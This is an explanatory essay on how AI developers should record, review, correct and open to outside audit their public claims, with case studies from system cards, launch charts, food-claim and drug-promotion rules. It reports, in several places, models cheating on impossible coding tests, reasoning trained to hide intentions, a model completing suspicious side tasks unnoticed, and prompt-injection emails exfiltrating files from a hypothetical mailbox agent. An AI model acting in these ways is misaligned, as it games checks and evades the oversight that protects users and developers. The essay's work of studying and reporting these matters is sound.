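When a new attack is discovered, staff should reopen claims about that kind of attack for every product, including those that nobody has yet tried it on. An incident can also affect claims about several products. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward signal during training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A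 model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out its real intentions, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence about its behaviour. Redwood noted that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on this kind of evidence, so few of its claims may have needed changing. To find them, staff would still have to search the registry by type of evidence as well as by product.

A failure can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, describes how Anthropic revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters). In a case like this, the company has to check every claim it made during those eleven months that assumed the filters were working, as well as changing its current wording.

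### Evaluation Cards: a public registry of results

Evaluation Cards, which the EvalEval coalition launched in June 2026, is close to a public registry for AI, but its entries are test results instead of sentences. To decide what a good report should contain, the team extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers, selected from 748 candidates, and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Developers have rarely filled in long forms, so the team wrote software that collects results from existing databases.

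According to the body of the paper, the collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. The abstract gives 101,843 results, probably from an earlier count. A registry of the paper's own claims would have caught the difference.

*Evaluation Cards* gives every score an address with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. Its example is the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH". The address shows that the score belongs to the MATH family, comes from a composite by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and measures accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark. The same structure could break down a safety average such as OLMo 2's 80.6.

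The website then adds four signals:

- Reproducibility: whether the basic settings needed to rerun the test are available. The check does not cover hardware or random seeds.
- Completeness: how many of 28 documentation fields are filled in. A full record can still describe a poor test.
- Provenance: whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and which risks the benchmark carries.
- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed. The threshold ignores sample size. On a 40-question test, a gap of three questions exceeds it, and chance alone often produces a gap that large.

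The EvalEval Coalition never estimates a missing score, and it shows undisclosed details as gaps beside the disclosed ones. Every number cites its source document. Results from developers and outsiders stay in separate rows even when both tested the same model on the same benchmark. The coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* adds that nobody edits old snapshots of the data. Corrections go into a later, dated version, so anyone who cited an older number can still find it.

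The paper gives figures for the missing setup details that EvalEval reports to policymakers. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6%, and temperature, which controls how random the answers are, was missing from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none. Some of these details may exist in documents that the software did not read, but a customer would have to find them.

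Independent checks were also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported results. Among the remaining 1.8%, scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of pairs. But when the team looked only at the 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by that much in 51.9% of groups. The paper's introduction gives the 51.9% figure, and the 7.2% comes later. Both are correct, but anyone who quotes either needs to say what it is a percentage of.

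Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks of AI agents. The safety figure is only partly reassuring, because the collection draws heavily on public benchmarks and leaderboards, while many of the safety results in system cards come from tests that only the developer can run.

Evaluation Cards can show that a score has no independent support, but it does not set the wording a company may use for that score or record which sentences a reviewer rejected. The best model for a public list that does both comes from the food sector.

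### The EU register of health claims

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) covers nutrition claims, such as "low fat", and health claims in commercial communications about food, but not in the press or scientific publications. The European Commission maintains a public register of all permitted nutrition claims and all health claims it has authorised or refused.

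One entry in the European Commission's *EU Register on nutrition and health claims* (2013) permits the sentence "Barley grain fibre contributes to an increase in faecal bulk". The conditions of use require the food to be high in that fibre, as the regulation defines "high fibre". The entry also cites the scientific opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the law that authorised the claim. For a refused claim, the register gives the reason for refusal instead of conditions of use.

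According to the Irish food authority FSAI, any business may use an authorised health claim if its product meets the conditions, but it should keep as close as possible to the official wording. A company must apply for authorisation to make an unlisted claim. In *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012), the European Commission refused some claims because even extra conditions and warnings would not have cleared up the confusion they caused.

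AI companies could copy much of this. Publishing refused claims would let customers check a suspicious phrase and save competitors from proposing it again. Conditions of use would separate whether a claim is fair from whether a particular product qualifies for it. The refusals in the 2012 regulation are also a useful precedent for refusing "Courier blocks prompt injection", because no footnote could fix that claim.

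This process would be too slow for AI claims. EFSA published its opinion on barley fibre in 2011, and the Commission authorised the claim in May 2012. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. A year-long review of a claim about one of these models would probably end after customers had moved to another. The 2012 regulation also gave businesses six months to adapt, which is far too long for a false security claim, and MLPerf's three business days are more suitable.

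Courier also faces attackers, so its resistance to hidden instructions may be different next year, while barley's effect on digestion will be the same. And a test of Courier 4.1 supports claims about only one product, whereas every company that sells barley can use the same decision about it.

A register for AI claims could take its time approving sentence patterns, then quickly approve the evidence for each claim that uses them. For example, an industry body might spend a year agreeing on "In our [month] test of [product and version], [number] of [number] attacks succeeded", with conditions on the scoring rule, the number of distinct attacks and the expiry date. Each company would then only have to show that its latest test met the conditions.

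### Correcting a published claim

A correction should appear where the claim appeared, with the date, the old and new wording, and the reason for the change. The old wording lets people recognise the sentence they quoted, and the reason lets them judge whether related claims have the same problem. The company should also write to those who repeated the claim, since few people reread a launch post. All of these steps are necessary when a safety figure changes, but not when the company fixes a spelling mistake.

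Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 contains a correction that meets only part of this standard. Anthropic gave the models programming tasks that it had secretly made impossible, and measured how often they cheated, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. It then repeated the tasks with an instruction not to cheat. Anthropic published one set of rates in May and replaced them in September:

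| Cheating rate | May 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, no instruction | 47% | 51% |
| Opus 4, told not to cheat | 5% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4, no instruction | 45% | 51% |
| Sonnet 4, told not to cheat | 10% | 7% |

In a footnote to the new table, Anthropic gave the old and new rates for the instructed models and admitted an error in the figure for Opus 4, but did not explain what had gone wrong. The caption still says the instruction reduced cheating "by over 9×" for Opus 4 and 4.5 times for Sonnet 4, although the corrected figures give about 2.7 and 7.3 times. It also still says that Opus 4 did better with the instruction and suggests that it may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4, but the corrected figures favor Sonnet 4 on both points. If a registry entry for the 5% figure had listed the sentences that depended on it, whoever changed the figure would have seen that the caption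 had to change too.

The changelog for Claude Opus 4.6 is much better. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered two scores on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, after improved software detected more cheating. Each entry has a date, the old and new scores, and a reason. For the model working alone, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it found 11 suspect answers, blocked the leaked solutions and ran those questions again. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Because Anthropic described both treatments, a reader can work out that marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered the team's score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

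Other Anthropic changelogs are less consistent. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" without giving a reason. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the findings of an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the group's latest report, but the changelog doesn't include the earlier version.

The entry for Opus 4.5 is frank but incomplete. Anthropic admitted that it had wrongly described its training data for ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It had trained the model on material from both the public training set and the public test set. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores on puzzles the model had not trained on. Anthropic did not point out that the first chart may therefore have shown results on puzzles the model had already seen.

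Without a changelog, readers depend on someone having saved the old page. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies to trace changes to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The first copy on 3 September listed the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. By that evening the listed rate was 2%, and the next day it was 4.2% again. The maths score listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

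Some changes helped Anthropic's models, and OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of available performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that late changes are not unusual, but that companies should report what has changed about the test. Without that information, a customer who read 2% on Thursday and 4.2% on Friday couldn't tell whether OpenAI had rerun the test, changed the settings or fixed a typing error.

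Telling the people who repeated a claim is often easier than it sounds. OpenAI had sent Fortune and other outlets an advance draft that gave Astra 98.6% on another puzzle test, ARC-AGI-3, while the live post gave 99.99%. A company that sends out drafts already has a list of the journalists who may print the old number. For Courier, the company would send this notice to the outside researcher, its resellers and any journalist who had quoted the claim, and post it at the top of the launch page:

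> **Correction, 20 November 2026.** This page said that none of 300 emails with hidden instructions got a private file out of the mailbox in our October test of Courier 4.1, and that up to about 1% of such emails could succeed. Our test mailbox held only 40 messages. An outside researcher has since repeated the test with 5,000 messages in the mailbox, and 6 of 300 emails succeeded. The page now gives both results and says that, in a large mailbox, up to about 4% of such emails could succeed.

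## Reviewing a claim inside the organisation before publication

A reviewer stopped the one-sided paragraph about Courier's 300 emails only because they happened to know about Postbox-500. An approval queue makes this kind of check routine by giving each reviewer specific things to look for.

### A queue for Courier

No standard prescribes the review steps, so these are recommendations. The writer submits the page exactly as customers will see it, including the headline and pictures. The writer also attaches the claim card for every claim, the results behind every number, and a list of the company's recent tests of the same kind of attack, published or not. Reviewers would see Postbox-500 on that list even if nobody remembered it.

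| Reviewer | What they check | When they may block |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who did not write the draft | Every figure and chart, against the test logs | A figure, label or bar is wrong, or a relevant result is missing |
| Editor | The claim card, the wording lists, and what a colleague takes the page to mean | The page implies more than the evidence supports |
| Security engineer | Whether any detail would help an attacker | The page gives away a working attack that the company has not fixed |
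| Lawyer | Advertising law, privacy law and contracts | The lawyer can name the rule that the page breaks |
| Test lead | The final version, after everyone else's edits | A statement about the test is false |

The analyst checks the claim first, because polishing a sentence is pointless if its number is wrong. The editor, engineer and lawyer can then work at the same time. The test lead reads last because late edits can undo earlier ones. A lawyer worried about promising too much might replace "up to about 1% of emails like these could still succeed" with "no security measure is perfect", which sounds careful but removes the only information about how often Courier might fail.

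The security engineer needs a similar limit. Publishing the text of a successful attack email could help criminals, but reporting that 6 of 300 emails succeeded usually won't. The engineer can therefore remove the text but not the count.

If reviewers disagree, a named executive who runs neither sales nor the product should decide. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, often had to settle arguments between the company's safety researchers and its commercial team. Someone that senior can end a dispute quickly, but a technology chief is also responsible for shipping products.

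The log records each version, who changed what and why, and how any dispute ended. It should also include a hash of the approved page, so anyone can later check whether the company published the version the reviewers signed.

### How many reviewers, and for which drafts

A single reviewer is fast and clearly responsible, but few people can check statistics, security and law equally well. Adding reviewers catches more errors but also blocks more sound drafts. Suppose four people can each block a draft for any reason, and each wrongly objects to one sound draft in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they will block about 34% of sound drafts (1 − 0.9^4). Restricting each reviewer to one subject reduces this problem.

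Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes a committee of this kind. Four senior executives reviewed custom AI projects for Google Cloud customers, and all four had to agree. Requiring unanimity makes sense when deciding whether to build a system that might harm people, but it would be a slow way to settle small differences in wording.

A company also has to decide which drafts need a full review. If it publishes 60 items about Courier in a month and a full review takes four hours of staff time, reviewing everything in full takes 240 hours. But perhaps 45 of the items only repeat approved wording from the registry, and an editor can check each in six minutes. If ten others need an hour each and only five need the full review, the total falls to 34.5 hours.

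This works only if someone sorts the drafts correctly, and a writer in a hurry will tend to think a draft is minor. Fixed rules are safer. Any new number, chart, comparison with a competitor or claim that attacks failed should get the full review, even in a one-line social media post. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported that Google was testing something similar for its research papers. It used a questionnaire to assess projects for risk, and expected most papers to need no extra vetting.

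### Deadlines and vetoes

The queue takes a week, with two working days for the analyst, two for the next three reviewers and one for the test lead. The rule for missed deadlines matters more than the exact time allowed. A late draft should go to the reviewer's deputy, and then to the executive who settles disputes. Silence should not count as approval, because false claims will then get through in busy weeks, or as refusal, because a reviewer can then bury an awkward finding by ignoring it.

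Product launches put the most pressure on the review queue. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. A week of review would have taken most of that time. When testing finishes just before a launch, a company can leave the newest results out of the launch post and publish them a week later.

The test team should be able to veto a false statement about its own test. It knows best what it measured, and its members' reputations depend on the result. But testers can be too cautious or too attached to their own method, and a team that could block publication could hide a test it had run badly. The veto therefore shouldn't cover tone, layout or the decision to publish. If the executive overrules the team, the log should contain the reason, and the testers should be free to take their names off the document.

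### How drug companies review promotion

Drug companies have reviewed promotional claims this way for decades, usually calling the process "medical, legal and regulatory review". A medical reviewer compares each claim with the clinical evidence, a regulatory reviewer compares it with the drug's approved label, and a lawyer checks it for legal risks.

US law doesn't require such a committee, but it gives drug companies good reason to have one. They must send promotional material for prescription drugs to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they first use it. For drugs approved early on less complete evidence, under the FDA's accelerated programme, they must generally send it 30 days before use. In the European Union, Directive 2001/83/EC requires a company that sells a medicine to have a scientific service in charge of information about it. The company must also keep a sample of every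 advertisement and a record of its audience and date of first use.

The ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, has more detailed sign-off rules in its code of practice. A doctor or pharmacist who didn't develop the promotional material must certify it in its final form, and nobody may amend it afterwards. The certificate must state, among other things, that the material presents the facts about the medicine fairly and truthfully. Companies must recertify material still in use at least every two years, and keep the certificates for at least three years after the material was last used.

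An AI company could copy all of this except the two-year interval, which is far too long for a claim about Courier. But a drug reviewer can compare a leaflet line by line with the approved label, whose wording the regulator has already accepted. Courier's reviewers have only a claim card that their colleagues wrote, so the analyst has to go back to the test logs.

Drug promotion also shows that a reviewer can miss a false claim when the document behind it is wrong. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to US charges that included promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18, a use the FDA had not approved. It paid $3 billion to resolve these and other allegations. The Justice Department alleged that the company had helped prepare a journal article that reported a trial in young people as a success, although the trial had failed to show that the drug worked. A reviewer who checked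 a sales leaflet against that article would have found that they agreed.

### The charts at the GPT-5 launch

Errors can reach the public when nobody checks the numbers properly. For example, OpenAI's presentation launching GPT-5 in August 2025 included two faulty charts, one showing coding deception and the other showing scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

| Chart | What OpenAI displayed | Correction |
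|---|---|---|
| Coding deception | GPT-5 at 50.0%, with a shorter bar than o3 at 47.4% | GPT-5 at 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 without extended reasoning at 52.8%, with a taller bar than o3 at 69.1%; o3's bar was the same height as GPT-4o's at 30.8% | Same scores, redrawn bars |

The displayed figures appear in FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025). PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* covers both corrections. The SWE-bench chart had the opposite mistake from the deception chart. Its labels were right but its bars were wrong, which made GPT-5 look better.

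The analyst's step would have caught both. A rough version doesn't require the test results. If a chart's axis starts at zero, dividing each bar's height by its label should give the same answer for every bar. If it doesn't, something is wrong, and the analyst needs the results table to find out what. Comparing the slide with the launch post would also have revealed a problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) said that GPT-5 with extended reasoning was "less deceptive than o3 across the board", which the displayed figures contradicted.

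Software that draws charts from the results table would prevent both mistakes. If tiredness was the cause, as Altman said, a rule against editing slides the night before a launch would also prevent them. Mistakes are harder to correct in video. Futurism's *Off the Charts* noted that OpenAI had fixed the charts in its blog post but that the originals were still in the livestream.

An editor could also have questioned the SWE-bench score, because the launch post explains that OpenAI used a fixed subset of 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. GPT-5's best score, 74.9%, comes to about 357 tasks. If it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score on the full benchmark would have been about 71%. That caveat should appear beside any comparison with a rival that attempted all 500.

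### What AI developers have disclosed

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published who, if anyone, had to approve those slides. More is public about how it approves models. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed other models.

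Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, calls this testimony encouraging. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members serve part-time, has dedicated staff. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell whether publishing a misleading system card would qualify.

Most of the public information about Google's internal review is about research papers. After what it called the departure of "a prominent researcher", Google wrote in its 2021 update that it had changed its research review "to increase consistency and transparency". The update doesn't describe the new rules.

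Much of the remaining evidence comes from leaks, interviews and resignation messages. This record is lopsided because news reports may reveal that a reviewer softened a true finding, but there is no public trace when a reviewer quietly stops a false claim.

### When review suppresses findings

The strongest argument against approval queues is that people can use them to stop true statements as easily as false ones. Companies rarely need to order anyone to lie, because a reviewer can ask for gentler wording, another round of comments or a later date, and each request weakens the finding.

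Google's "sensitive topics" review, which began in 2020, is the best-documented example. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation published in Insurance Journal, drew on internal messages and interviews. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing topics such as bias in Google's own services, the oil industry, China and self-driving vehicles. According to Reuters, Google asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers.

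One of the papers was about content recommendation systems. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The draft had warned that the technology could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version says that such systems can promote accurate information and diverse content. Both statements may be true, so a reviewer checking each sentence for errors would have passed either version.

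Another paper showed that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Dastin and Dave obtained an email in which one of the authors, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, listed edits that Google's lawyers had required. Google disputed that the lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said that it had no issue with the topic and had found legal terms used inaccurately. The edits can be tested by asking whether each one could have corrected an error:

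| Required edit | Could it have corrected an error? |
|---|---|
| Change "concerns" to "considerations" | No, because the authors were reporting their own judgement |
| Change "dangers" to "risks" | Possibly, if the harm was uncertain |
| Delete the word "breach" | Possibly, because the word has a legal meaning |
| Delete references to Google technology | No, unless a reference was wrong |
| Delete the finding about copyrighted text | Only if the finding was false |

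Google's explanation fits the edit involving "breach" well but the first edit badly. The last edit probably protected the company from lawsuits, which is part of a lawyer's job. But a finding that might embarrass Google in court doesn't break any law, so the lawyer could not have removed it under the rules for Courier's queue.

The dispute over a paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, also concerned accuracy. Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* reports that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October 2020 and got approval the next day. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, later said teams had to allow two weeks for review. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that he also told staff the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Dean complained that it dwelled on harms without discussing work to reduce them. He later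 criticised the citing of environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", apparently referring to the same paper. Gebru defended the citation. She says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

If Dean was right about the data, the error was serious, but the authors could have corrected it and added the missing research. In an approval queue, reviewers should be able to reopen an approved paper when they discover an error, but they should have to identify it and give the authors a chance to fix it.

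### Later disputes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the summary in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others, including comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. They also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. DeepMind said it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged changing its policy.

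Carlini, who had complained about the lawyers' edits four years earlier, supports part of this account under his own name. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that he was leaving DeepMind because getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He did not describe his specific complaints, so his post supports the general trend but not the individual allegations.

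A company can have good reasons to keep a method secret or to fix a flaw before announcing it. But secrecy should limit what the company says elsewhere. If DeepMind withheld a fair test that Gemini lost, it could not honestly claim in a launch post that Gemini was the best at that task. Likewise, Courier's makers may keep their Postbox-500 result private only if they don't advertise the 300 emails.

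Recent disputes at OpenAI have mainly concerned economic research, but they also raise the question of who decides what the public learns. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays a WIRED report that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm". Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon replied internally that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems. Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* adds that at least two employees reportedly quit over the conflict.

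A 2026 New York Times report, summarised by Saunders in *AI Politics 13*, made more specific allegations. Anonymous sources said that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had stopped or sidelined studies on topics including AI's environmental impact, its long-term economic effects and how ChatGPT influences users' career choices. Lehane said on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." The sources described a harsher rule, under which OpenAI would not publish a problem until it had a solution.

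Choosing practical research over speculative research is reasonable, and long-term economic forecasts are especially uncertain. The rule the sources described would be much harder to defend for security findings. A short delay while engineers fix a flaw is sensible, but nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so under that rule a company might never publish a failed test of it. OpenAI says on its economic research page that it works with outside economists and supports "independent inquiry", but that doesn't show what happened to the company's internal studies.

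Complaints about OpenAI's publication decisions began before these cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what the company published. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gave "more freedom to publish" as one reason for leaving, but also called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

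Fear of punishment can stop employees from submitting a finding for review. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns or disagreeing (Yicai, 2026, *三名遭解雇安全研究员发布联名公开信 OpenAI回应*). It also said its investigation had found problems beyond those in their letter. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

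### Limiting the reviewers

These disputes suggest four safeguards for a company that wants to stop false claims without suppressing true ones.

Reviewers should give written reasons for every required change, and each reason should name either an error or a harm from a short list. For Courier, the list might contain working attacks on unfixed flaws, personal data, other companies' confidential information, trade secrets and breaches of a named law. It would not include embarrassment to the organisation. Reviewers could still suggest gentler wording, but authors could refuse it. An omission should count as an error if it would mislead readers, as the missing Postbox-500 result would have done. Reviewers must apply that rule to good and bad news alike, or it becomes another way to demand a positive tone.

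Authors also need a right to appeal to someone outside the chain of people who refused the draft, such as a board member or a scientist from another division. The appeal should have its own deadline, perhaps ten working days, because a finding about this year's model may be worthless by next year. A delay of more than a month should count as a refusal, so that authors are given reasons and can appeal.

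The fourth safeguard is a record of refusals, which should include studies that managers stop before anyone writes a draft. Google's researchers had to consult other departments before pursuing a sensitive topic, and the allegations about Lehane involve whole projects, so a log that begins with the first draft would omit both.

The record can also reveal a bias that no single edit proves. Suppose that in one year reviewers make 20 changes to research papers that affect how good the company's products look, and 17 of them make the products look better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 17 or more of the 20 would favour the products only about 0.1% of the time. That assumption may be wrong, because researchers might exaggerate problems more often than benefits. Still, a result like this would justify rereading all 20 changes. The company should count changes to marketing copy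 separately, since most corrections there ought to make the product look worse.

A company could publish yearly totals of how many drafts its staff submitted, how many the reviewers changed or refused and on what grounds, and how many appeals succeeded, without revealing secrets. Readers would still have to trust that the company's review log was complete. Staff may stop submitting papers they expect reviewers to refuse, and a reviewer who wants to protect a product can record the reason as "inaccurate".

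## Outside reviewers and the power to redact

One way to find out whether a company's own reviewers are honest is to let an outsider check the company's claim against the same evidence. The company will usually want to review the outsider's report before it is published, because the report may contain a trade secret or a working attack.

Suppose Courier's makers give an outside laboratory their source code and test logs. The laboratory's draft report contains the text of six attack emails that worked, the success rate of the attack emails, and the conclusion that Courier is not ready for confidential mail. Under the rule for Courier's own security engineer, the company could redact the six emails but not the success rate. But a contract that lets the company remove "confidential information" covers both, because nobody outside the company knew either before the laboratory wrote them down.

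### Terms to settle before the work starts

Evaluators and AI companies negotiate their own terms. The right-hand column is a recommended design.

| Term | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may cut | Anything non-public | A short list, such as working attacks on unfixed flaws, personal data and named trade secrets |
| Who decides | The company | The company proposes cuts, and a referee whom both sides chose in advance settles disputes |
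| Disclosure of cuts | None | The evaluator states where each cut is, the reason for it, and whether a conclusion depended on it |
| Conclusions | The company may edit them | The company may point out errors, and the evaluator decides what to change |
| Delay | Until the company is ready | Ten working days, or longer for an unfixed flaw, with a final date in the contract |
| Later access | The company may end it at any time | Access lasts for a fixed term, and the company must publish its reason for ending it early |

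Disclosure matters most, because readers can allow for a gap only if they know about it. Even then, a count of the redactions doesn't help much. Suppose the laboratory relied on ten pieces of evidence, three of them worrying, and the company redacted five. A random choice of five would remove all three worrying ones about 8% of the time (21 of the 252 possible choices). A company that chose deliberately could remove all three every time and still give a plausible reason for each redaction. The laboratory should therefore be free to say whether the missing evidence made it more worried or less.

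A right to veto the whole report is harder to spot from outside. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, blocks the two most critical and allows the other eight to be published unchanged. Every published review can truthfully state that the company made no redactions. If the company had to announce each review at the start, people would notice that two never appeared.

A long delay can do nearly as much damage as a veto, because customers may have moved to Courier 4.2 by the time a critical report on 4.1 comes out. The company needs a few days to look for errors, and longer if engineers have to fix a flaw first, so the contract should set a date when the evaluator may publish regardless.

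### Redactions in the company's own report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-documented example of these terms in practice. In the reports, Anthropic assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and it removes some passages before publication. METR reads the full version and publishes its opinion of both the argument and the cuts.

In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR judged that Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions justified them on balance, and that the published report marked them accurately.

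The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers applied the same four tests as in the pilot to its five redactions:

| Test | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic remove? | It labelled four passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety |
| Justification | Are the stated reasons right? | Largely. One of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and the safety label should also have mentioned operational security |
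| Balance | Do the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes for all five, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Did the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | It had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

Any company could use these tests on its own documents, but they apply only to passages that someone wrote and then removed. A company can also leave a fact out of the report from the start. Anthropic told METR several things privately that were not in the report, and METR did not assess whether each one should have been included.

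Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly stronger than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in the report's other experiments. In a claim registry, Anthropic's message would have changed the original claim's status to "challenged" the same day.

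Anthropic used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the training tasks. Anthropic had people do a basic check of those tasks, which removed much of METR's concern, but a claim based on the scan should still say that it missed 4% of the tasks.

METR sometimes withdrew a criticism entirely after receiving a private answer. It left each withdrawn criticism in the review and marked it "Issue resolved by private correspondence". Readers can't judge the private answer, but they know that METR had an objection and that the answer settled it.

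METR published separate reviews of the original sabotage report, from 11 February 2026, and the revised version, from 3 March, as it later did with Anthropic's February risk report. It recommended that people read the first, and promised a further review if changes in the public version affected its opinion.

### Redactions in the reviewer's report

In those reviews, the redactions were in Anthropic's report. When evaluators start publishing what they learned inside a company, the company will also want to redact the evaluators' text.

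A company that approves facts before anyone drafts the public report has less opportunity to ask for a gentler tone, though it can still withhold an embarrassing fact. METR followed this order for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several AI companies shared their most capable internal models and a wide range of unpublished information. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

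Some of METR's work for Anthropic had much weaker protection. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote a risk report with a section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review and redact any part of it. They said that Anthropic had redacted nothing, that they had changed no conclusions, and that Anthropic's feedback had led only to small changes in wording and method. The disclosure is exemplary because it covers both the company's powers and how it used them, but it can't show whether the possibility of a veto made the reviewers write more cautiously.

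Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms. Anthropic had announced some new terms five days earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators study the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

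Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions. It kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so it would be misleading to say that "independent evaluators have full access".

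OpenAI announced its own terms for outside reviewers in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI had supported outside teams in testing early model versions with their own methods since GPT-4. But METR had needed OpenAI's approval to publish the June 2026 findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the right to publish independently is a real improvement.

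A right to request a delay is weaker than a right to impose one, although an evaluator that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a request. Any claim that mentions an assessment should state what the assessment covered, because the absence of criticism of a product means nothing if the product was outside the agreed scope.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

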